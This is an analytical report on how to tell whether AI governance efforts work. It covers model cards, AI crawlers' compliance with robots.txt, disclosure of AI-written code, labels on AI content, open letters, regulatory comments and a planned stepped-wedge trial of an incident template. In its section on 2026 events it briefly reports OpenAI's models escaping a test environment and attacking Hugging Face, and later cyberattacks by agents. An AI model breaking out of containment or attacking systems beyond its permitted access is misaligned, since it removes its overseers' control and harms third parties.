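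Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The researchers added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the models' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

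In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. Chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference between the batches as the researchers' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger one. In a group of 16, one model whose downloads tripled by chance would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models.

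Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success, since cards are partly meant to warn people away from unsuitable uses. A frank limitations section might well reduce downloads. And because an employee wrote the cards, the experiment couldn't show whether developers would start writing better ones. At most, it suggests that developers who did so might gain some users. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

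### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. A website owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The convention dates from 1994 and is not legally binding, so it works only if crawler operators choose to follow it.

Owners of websites often used for AI training data tightened their robots.txt files after ChatGPT and similar models arrived, according to research by Longpre and co-authors cited in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). The owners restricted OpenAI and other well-known companies the most.

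Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks. They first allowed nearly everything, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limited most of them to one section of the site, and finally banned most of them from every page. Eight crawlers, including Google's, kept their normal access in the last two versions.

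On average, crawlers followed the 30-second delay rule in 62% of their requests, the one-section rule in 31% and the ban in 26%. The 62% is a poor measure of the delay rule's effect, because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before the rule was introduced. Results varied widely among AI crawlers.

| Crawler | Company | Had promised to obey | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the permitted section | Obeyed the full ban |
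|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of requests. Under the full ban, a crawler was allowed to request only the robots.txt file, so one that read the file and requested nothing else would score 100%.

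Delayed checks of robots.txt may explain why OpenAI's crawlers fully obeyed the strictest rule, a ban, but complied poorly with a milder one. Kim and colleagues found that some AI crawlers go more than a week without checking the file. The milder rule already excluded crawlers from most of the site, so a crawler that took two weeks to check the file again would seem to break that rule and then obey the ban. Trying the versions of robots.txt in a different order on several sites would test this explanation.

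Applebot may also have been following the rules despite its low score. Apple says that Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler if a file mentions Google's crawler but not Apple's, and this file let Google's crawler in. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a separate six-month test in which Applebot respected robots.txt, as did six of the eight other AI crawlers that visited, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. The two studies therefore largely agree about the big American developers.

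Smaller operators did much worse. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* also tested 23 third-party crawlers, and 20 of them never requested the file. In the university experiment, headless browsers, which load pages without a screen and often hide who is collecting the data, followed the ban in 1% of requests. The crawler run by BrightEdge, a search-marketing company, ignored the full ban even though the company had said it would respect such rules.

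Even if every crawler followed a site's ban, the site's text could still end up in a model, because developers also use ready-made collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, which may contain copies from before the ban. The logs record whether a company's crawler visits a page, but the site owner probably cares more about what the company trains on.

### Who discloses AI-written code?

Many open-source projects let strangers propose code changes, which maintainers review before accepting. Coding assistants have made it easy to produce changes that look fine but take a long time to check, so many projects now ask contributors to say when they have used AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found that, among the AI policies of 281 projects, 49% require disclosure and about 5% say it isn't required.

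It is much less clear how many contributors comply. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked for disclosures in pull requests from January to September 2026. The median disclosure rate was 4.6% in eight projects outside quantum computing, all of which ask for disclosure on the form contributors fill in. It was 0.4% in eleven quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure.

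This doesn't show that asking raises disclosure tenfold, because the two groups of projects differ in many other ways and rates varied more within each group than between them. In some projects, one person made most of the disclosures in the code's history (up to 97%), so the project's rate may reflect that person's habit.

Null compliance is a problem here too, because nobody knows how many of the changes without a disclosure involved AI. If a tenth of all changes involved AI, a disclosure rate of 4.6% would mean that AI use was disclosed in nearly half of them, but if half of all changes involved AI, it was disclosed in only 9% of them.

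*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These contributors are probably less conscientious than most, and maintainers may have flagged some of the pull requests because the contributors hid their AI use, so the disclosure rate among all AI users could be considerably higher.

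In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) searched GitHub for saved changes whose descriptions named an AI tool, and found that 29.5% of 14,300 credited the tool with writing or helping with the code. Most of the others mentioned AI for a different reason, such as adding support for Copilot to a program. The figure isn't a disclosure rate, because the search would have missed anyone who used AI without mentioning it. It also may not describe well-known projects, because although Kraishan reports including only projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, the paper's table shows 93% of the sample below that number.

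Code changes that mentioned Claude credited it 80.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan thinks this is because the communities around each tool have formed their own norms. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds a line crediting Claude by default. The share of explicit credits in the sample also jumped from 6% in July 2025 to 59% in September. It is more plausible that many developers started using the same tool in that time than that thousands changed their minds about honesty.

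Some projects work against this default in their written instructions for coding agents, but open-source projects haven't settled on a norm yet. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that among projects with rules about commit messages (the descriptions saved with each change), 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. For pull requests, about 6% require disclosure and 2% forbid it.

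### What happens to contributors who disclose?

Contributors have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of about 240 people who review code, 64.9% said they initially trust a change less if AI wrote it. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% said they would block AI-written code until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for human-written code. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were also less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the code had passed its automatic tests.

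Records of actual reviews show a smaller difference. Kraishan found that pull requests that credited AI received 3.7 comments on average, compared with 3.1 for those that only mentioned it. Questions made up 38% of the comments in the first group and 31% in the second, and the tone was close to neutral in both. This is mildly reassuring, but the second group consists largely of pull requests for AI features, not ones whose contributors hid their use of AI, so the comparison can't show what a contributor risks by disclosing.

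Maintainers want contributors to disclose AI use partly so that they can review AI-written code more closely. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes a project policy which says that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". If the policy works as intended, contributors who disclose get extra scrutiny, and those who hide their AI use may avoid it. Careful contributors might accept this because they want good reviews, but careless ones, whom maintainers most need to identify, have the most reason to hide their AI use.

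Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, say it is unclear whether disclosure rules affect what contributors write. Projects adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could estimate the effect using difference-in-differences, with later adopters as the comparison group. They would still need to distinguish an increase in disclosure from an increase in AI use.

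*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, neither of which strictly enforced its disclosure policy. Most statements were one or two sentences long, though researchers surveyed for the study generally expected a few sentences or a short paragraph. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It contained every detail that readers expect, so it would get full marks on a checklist, but it can hardly have described how 95 different teams had used AI. Those 95 are less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, so word-for-word copying may be rare.

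### Labels and training for users

Researchers can run randomised trials with individual users. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a trial in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Researchers randomly assigned them to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. The label did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

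If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 530 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but it would have detected one if the label had made most readers much more sceptical.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most online panels. Half saw a text with an AI label and half saw the same text without one. Those who saw the label rated the text as less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

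The two results are compatible, because a reader can doubt an article's facts and still find its argument convincing. If the article was accurate, though, lower trust means the label made readers' judgement worse. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out a similar gap in research on images. In one earlier experiment, labels reduced belief in AI-generated pictures, but every picture was misleading, so the result can't show whether labels also make people doubt harmless ones. Another experiment compared ten label designs, all of which made people think that AI had generated or edited the content without changing how much they engaged with it.

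*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, about 7% higher than the control group's 51.4. The largest gains were in understanding data and in programming AI. A short role-play is unlikely to teach people to program AI, which suggests the lesson raised confidence at least as much as skill. The trained group did not rate itself significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade it (5.5 compared with 5.4).

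Experiments like these usually record answers within minutes of the label or lesson, when people still remember it and can often guess what the researchers hope to see. A habit is something a person still does weeks later without a reminder, such as checking an AI's answer before sending it to a client. Researchers could measure habits by following trained and untrained staff at one company for several months and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

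People are also poor judges of their own work with AI. Li and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. In Li and colleagues' own survey of 621 people who write quantum software, 79% said they review AI-generated code by hand, though some of them may only glance at it before approving it.

### What might hold among a few large developers?

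The robots.txt results are the most relevant to large developers because they include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, which followed a voluntary rule on a university website where they had little to gain or lose. The rule was precise, took little effort to follow and was easy to check, since any site owner can use the server log to identify a company that broke it. Large developers might well follow other requests of this kind. They have less reason to follow rules about their internal conduct, such as securing model weights or recording every incident, because outsiders can't see whether they do.

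Defaults could also matter a great deal. If Claude Code's credit line explains the jump in disclosures, one company's decision changed what thousands of programmers publish, while written policies in hundreds of projects had much less visible success. But a campaign to change such defaults would have to persuade only a few companies, so it would again be hard to judge from so few cases whether the campaign worked. Thousands of labelled code changes are good evidence of what Anthropic's default does, but not of whether Microsoft would agree to copy it.

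Large developers also leave gaps in their documentation, though probably for different reasons than people who leave sections of model cards blank. According to the 2025 transparency index, only four large developers published risk evaluations alongside their flagship models. A student who uploads a model may not have time to evaluate it, and 40 minutes of help or an automatic tool could fix that. A large developer has the staff, but its lawyers may prefer to leave the section empty.

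The experiment on downloads is probably least informative about large companies, because few people choose between ChatGPT and Claude by reading a model card. Small developers are still useful for testing the wording of a form. The non-profit could randomly send one of two versions of its incident template to each of several hundred small software companies and see which version gets clearer reports. However many small companies took part, the test would not show whether OpenAI would fill in the template.

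## Can open letters, advocacy and training programmes be credited with results?

A non-profit that wants OpenAI to fill in its incident template could publish an open letter, lobby the company's executives or train people who might later work there. All of these efforts depend on other people's decisions, so their results are harder to establish than those of an audit, where an auditor can test the same product twice. A campaigner has to find out why an executive changed her mind, perhaps years later and after a dozen other people had told her the same thing.

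The people who know most about such a decision also have reasons to misrepresent it. Campaigners need results to show their funders. A company may prefer to say it acted on principle, and its opponents may blame a lobby for something the company would have done anyway.

### Incidents, a letter, an essay and a pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. Seven weeks earlier, employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

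| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory outside testing |
| July | OpenAI's models escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face |
| 28 July | 1,171 employees of AI companies publish their letter |
| 26 August | METR publishes an outside investigation of the attack |
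| 12 September | Amodei promises "embedded evaluators" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises the same |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic says METR staff have employee-level access |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors |

Amodei mentions the attack, and the promise fits what went wrong, as we would expect if the attack influenced Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: the attack and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He also says that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

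His proposals had also changed since June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had asked for outside tests before release, which he compared to aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder. By September he wanted evaluators to examine training and internal processes as well as finished models. An attack during internal testing is a good reason for the change, but so is the use of AI to build AI. An internal plan for embedded evaluators from before July would be evidence against the attack being the cause.

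On 28 July, Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said companies might have to pace AI development, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). Amodei's essay came more than six weeks later, so it can't have been what first persuaded Altman.

The essay very probably determined when OpenAI promised embedded evaluators and how it worded the promise. Altman replied the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he agreed with Amodei by name, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says he promised evaluators the same employee-like access. OpenAI is very unlikely to have picked that day and that form of access by coincidence.

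But OpenAI might have let evaluators in eventually without the essay. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had already let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spend six days on site investigating the attack.

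OpenAI signed its agreements in November 2026. If it would have signed them in March 2027 without the essay, then the essay brought them forward by four months. That could be valuable when models improve quickly, but it is a much smaller claim than saying OpenAI has outside assessors because of Amodei.

### Did the employees' letter matter?

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so nobody can trace the September promises to its text. Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked it to the letter. But he had signed the letter, and Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, so his essay may show only that he still held views he had before the letter.

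The letter may have had more effect on people who hadn't known how many of their colleagues and competitors agreed with them. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on the letter that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In the assurance game between two companies, that knowledge could be enough to change what both do. Altman didn't sign, but he could see that Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer had. To test this, researchers would have needed to ask executives in June and again in August how many of their rivals they thought would accept a slowdown.

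It is also unclear how much the attack contributed to the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter came out days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the letter is about automated research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. If the organisers had a draft before the disclosure, the attack can't have prompted the letter, though it may have led many of the signatories to sign.

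Government pressure could explain part of what the companies did. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined it. Companies in that position might offer outside oversight to avoid stricter rules. If so, notes of meetings with officials should show companies offering evaluators before September. The White House accord came 17 days after the two promises, so it can't explain them unless the companies already knew what it would contain.

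The essay's timing doesn't help separate these causes. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) describes the days before the essay as a frenzy of headlines about AI safety, including news of another cyberattack by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic report on misuse of its models. A researcher who found that executives' views changed that week would have at least four possible explanations.

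On this evidence, the attack contributed to both promises, and Amodei's essay set the date and terms of OpenAI's promise. The letter may have made agreement easier, but little suggests that either company would have acted differently without it.

### What the evaluators received

A promise to give outside evaluators access is only formal adoption until they actually get it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices.

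OpenAI sets tighter terms for its outside assessors. It chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, and can withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this is much less access than Altman promised.

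Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he is glad that credible evaluators are doing the work at all. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. This is some reason to credit the accord with the November agreements, but we would also expect it if OpenAI had found the accord easier to satisfy.

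A second letter is just as hard to credit with results. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", which they said ruled out evaluators with other significant business with AI companies. The same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

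Anthropic's later terms for METR are closer to what the researchers wanted, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic was already negotiating with METR when the letter came out. In the week of the announcement, Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's negotiators may have mattered more than the letter or the Reuters report. Dated drafts of the contract would show when Anthropic gave up its veto, which would rule out later events as causes.

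### The 2023 request for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause, so the letter failed if its aim was to get one.

The letter's supporters can still argue that it had other effects. The White House promises and Anthropic's conditional pledge to pause both came later that year, which is consistent with the letter having made caution respectable. But Anthropic's pledge was closer to METR's proposal for safety frameworks than to a fixed pause for everyone. Amodei now says that pausing "made little sense" in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He is not a neutral judge, since he would have had to halt his own company's work,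 but his remark counts against the idea that the letter persuaded him.

Effects on public debate are even harder to isolate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, Google had just launched its chatbot Bard, and Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March. If newspapers published twice as many articles about the dangers of AI that April, any of these events could be responsible. Counting only the articles that mention the letter would show that journalists used it, but they might have written about the same dangers without it.

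Researchers could randomly assign people to read the letter or an unrelated text, then ask both groups whether they support a pause. This would help anyone drafting another letter by measuring how the text affects readers, but it wouldn't measure the attention a letter gets from famous signatories or news coverage.

Comparing the 2023 letter with the one from 2026 does not establish that letters work better when company insiders sign them, because insiders' willingness to sign may depend on what a letter asks for. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the 2023 letter. The leaders of all the major AI companies supported the Statement on AI Risk, which warned of extinction but asked for no restrictions. As of October 2025, none of them had signed a later statement that called for limits on developing superintelligence.

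Company leaders seem to sign letters that demand little of them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the 2026 letter asks the government to help develop tools and doesn't ask any company to stop. Organisers can get more impressive signatures by weakening the request, so the number and rank of signatories are a poor measure of a letter's influence. But the models were also far more capable in 2026, and one developer's agents had just attacked another company. Two letters are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

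### Credit, blame and job candidates

Amodei makes a broader claim for Anthropic's influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He writes that many people have joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

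This mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose strategy depends on the claim, and he doesn't say which practices or companies he means. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Its rivals would then get a false idea of what attracts people. To check the mechanism, a researcher could choose one practice, find out when candidates began mentioning it to a rival, and see whether the rival adopted it soon after. The researcher would also need a list of practices that candidates mentioned and rivals ignored.

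Opponents of a campaign can exaggerate its influence as well. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It describes a network of political committees, philanthropic organisations and advocacy groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

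Even if the allegation of coordination is entirely correct, it does not show that the network caused the companies to change course, because coordinated campaigns often fail. Shared funding explains why groups say similar things, but it is little evidence that they persuaded anyone. A critic who claims that this campaign worked needs the same kind of evidence as a campaigner who wants credit for it, such as an executive or official who changed position after meeting the network and gave its arguments as the reason.

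### What reaches regulators, and what they do with it

Companies and campaigners also write to regulators. An American federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Most comments are available online, so researchers can see who supplied which evidence.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, near-identical ones from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers sorted these into research, law, government documents and websites. On a hand-labelled test set, about 80% of the citations the model extracted were correct.

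Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many as businesses, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the more formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

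At least for public comments, these results are evidence against some researchers' worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature nobody else can match. However, a company can describe its own unpublished tests at length without citing anything, and a citation count would not measure this.

Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers" who broaden a regulator's options, while businesses advocate for a particular policy. The counts can't support this distinction, because the researchers didn't examine how commenters used their sources. A campaign group could cite fifty papers that all favour its own proposal. Groups of several kinds also promote their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

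The study traces evidence only up to its submission to the regulator. Many of the proposals hadn't led to a regulation, so the researchers had no final text to compare with the comments, and they acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had. To look for an effect, they would need to find passages that changed between a proposed rule and the final one, then check which commenters had asked for the change and whether the agency had other reasons to make it.

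An agency can cite a public comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to help their rules survive in court. If an advocacy group reports 30 agency citations to its funders, we should expect about 20 to have come without any change, and the agencies may have had other reasons for the changes that accompanied the other ten.

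Research on business influence is mixed. Early studies found little sign that companies' comments had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors, with more data, found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses influence final rules more than others do. Large computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. These studies also don't measure the advantages AI companies have in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

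The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a company hasn't necessarily captured a regulator just because a rule suits it. Likewise, a rule that a safety group favours doesn't prove that the group's advocacy worked. California's AB 2013 offers somewhat better evidence of influence, because legislators weakened the wording after industry objected. To attribute the change to lobbying, a researcher would still have to ask whether legislators had other reasons, such as doubts about whether small developers could comply.

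### Counting the graduates of a fellowship

Training programmes seem easier to evaluate, because the organisers know whom they taught. The obvious method is to ask former participants what they do now. Suppose a fellowship has trained 200 people in AI safety. Two years later, 90 of them (45%) answer a survey, and 70 of those 90 work in the field.

The organisers could report that 78% of respondents work in AI safety. But the share among all participants could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the 110 non-respondents work in the field, to 90%, if all of them do. People who left the field are probably less likely to answer, so the true figure is probably below 78%. The organisers could easily narrow the range by looking up the non-respondents' current jobs online.

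The survey should also ask what participants would have done without the fellowship. If 40 of the 70 say they would be doing similar work anyway, the fellowship can be credited with at most 30 of the people who replied. This number is uncertain, because grateful participants may give the programme too much credit and confident ones too little. Asking how much later participants would have entered the field is more informative than asking whether they would be in it, since a fellowship may speed up a career that would have happened anyway.

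Comparing fellows with rejected applicants is more reliable than asking fellows to guess what they would have done without the programme. But including all the rejected applicants would exaggerate the programme's effect, because the programme selects the stronger candidates. A fairer method is to identify, say, 60 borderline applicants and give 30 of them places by lottery. If 18 of the 30 fellows and 12 of the 30 others work in AI safety two years later, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, or six extra people. Groups this small give imprecise estimates, so the organisers would have to combine several years of lotteries. They would also have to persuade people they had turned down to answer the survey.

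Adding six people to the field may not add six people's worth of work. If a fellow takes a job at METR that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, METR gains little, and the benefit to the field depends on what the other candidate does instead. Employers could help estimate this by saying how their second choice compared with the fellow. The fellowship matters most where the employer would otherwise have left the job empty.

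## How should an effort be designed and funded when its effect is hard to see?

Organisers of a fellowship or campaign often don't ask what it achieved until the money is running out. By then it is too late to measure what people did before it started or to allocate places by lottery. A few inexpensive steps before launch make an effect much easier to detect. For example, the non-profit with the incident-reporting template could plan its evaluation before it contacts any of the two hundred makers of hiring software, then offer the template to a hundred of them in January and the other hundred in July.

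### Two waves of a hundred companies

In the months before January, the non-profit needs to find out how all two hundred companies already deal with faults, so it has to decide what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions cover only harm that has happened, while others include near misses. If a company moves from a narrow definition to a broad one when it adopts the template, it will report more incidents even if its staff notice no more faults. The non-profit also has to decide whether to count five hundred wrongful rejections with the same cause as one incident or five hundred, a problem Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved.

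Companies' automatic logs are a convenient but incomplete baseline. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A questionnaire would find more, but it might also prompt companies to start recording incidents. *Research participation effects* describes this problem in studies that question people repeatedly, where the first round can bias later ones. The non-profit could send its questionnaire to a random half of each wave and check whether that half later behaves differently from the other half.

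The non-profit should choose at random which companies get the template in January. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually receives the treatment but in random order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it for treatments that researchers already expect to do more good than harm, since nobody is denied them. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* objects that if researchers have no real doubt about the benefit, they can't justify delaying the treatment just to measure its effect. The design is easier to defend when the organisers can't reach everyone at once, which is probably true of the non-profit if it has only a few people to help companies set up the template.

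Suppose the results look like this.

| Companies that filed a report | July to December, before the template | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, offered the template in January | 10 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Second wave, offered it in July | 10 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

An estimated 12 more companies in the first wave filed reports because of the template. The number filing in that wave rose by 24, but 12 more companies in the second wave also started filing without the template, perhaps because of a new law. The estimate is uncertain. With a hundred companies in each wave, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24.

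The comparison ends in July, when the second wave gets the template. If companies typically take nine months to repair a fault, a six-month gap is too short to show whether the template leads to repairs. Repairs may also be too rare to study this way. If three companies repair their tools by June and the template makes no difference, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that all three are in the first wave.

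### Choosing the outcome and the scorer

Before January, the non-profit should write down which outcome will decide whether the template worked. Hospitals have found the number of incident reports, an obvious choice, hard to interpret. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department where reports increased after it introduced a new tool. The researchers didn't know the total number of errors, and couldn't separate the tool's effect from that of a better safety culture or show that patients were better off. In *Implementation and operation of incident learning across a newly‐created health system*, cancer radiotherapy staff filed frequent and varied reports, but after two years the researchers still found it hard to tell whether care had become safer.

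A rise in incident reports can be a good sign. *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* notes that higher reporting rates are associated with a well-established safety culture. But reports would also rise if the tools got worse.

The non-profit could avoid this problem by creating a known number of incidents. An outside tester could find a real fault in each company's tool and send the company a complaint, with the same amount of detail each time. The non-profit would then count how many of the two hundred companies record the complaint and how many fix the fault. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging different kinds of evidence about an AI system into one score, because a strong result can hide a serious weakness. The non-profit should likewise report the two counts separately,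 so that good record-keeping can't make up for a lack of repairs.

Staff should also write down their predictions, including how many second-wave companies will file reports before they get the template. If staff predict 15 but 22 do, they have underestimated what companies do without their help. A funder should remember this when the same staff estimate what their next project will add.

The staff shouldn't score the results, because they want the template to work and know who received it. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews of medical trials found that scorers who knew which patients had received the treatment could exaggerate its effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The bias seems to depend on how much judgement the scoring requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized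 Trials* found clear exaggeration for subjective outcomes, but almost none when it combined them with objective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, also found signs of exaggeration, but rated this evidence as low to moderate certainty.

An independent scorer is therefore most useful for judging how well each company investigated its faults. The scorer shouldn't know which wave a company belongs to. The template's headings would reveal this, so someone would first have to copy all the reports into a common format.

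Finally, the non-profit should keep a record of what went wrong, such as companies that never opened its email and forms that people abandoned halfway. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A longer form helps the recipient decide what to deal with first but makes people less likely to submit a report. Among the 49 experts they consulted, those who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted detail. If the record shows that most people gave up at the twentieth question, the non-profit can shorten the template for the second wave without affecting the comparison, which will have ended by then. The non-profit should also promise in January to publish the record, since it will be tempted to keep a bad result to itself.

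### What is a 60% chance of adoption worth?

Suppose the non-profit next asks a funder for $1 million to persuade the largest maker of hiring software to adopt the template. The funder thinks the company has a 60% chance of adopting it with the grant. Even without the grant, it puts the chance at 45%, because a reporting law may pass. The funder values adoption at $10 million, mostly because applicants would avoid harm.

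If the funder credited the grant with the whole 60%, the benefit would be $6 million. But the grant adds only 15 percentage points, so the expected net gain is

(0.60 − 0.45) × $10 million − $1 million = $0.5 million.

The result depends as much on the 45% as on the 60%. If the company has a 50% chance of adopting the template without the grant, the grant only breaks even.

Suppose the funder also doubts that persuasion works at all, and thinks the grant is equally likely to add 15 points or nothing. The expected benefit falls to $0.75 million, so funding the campaign loses $0.25 million on average, and the funder should refuse if it has to decide now.

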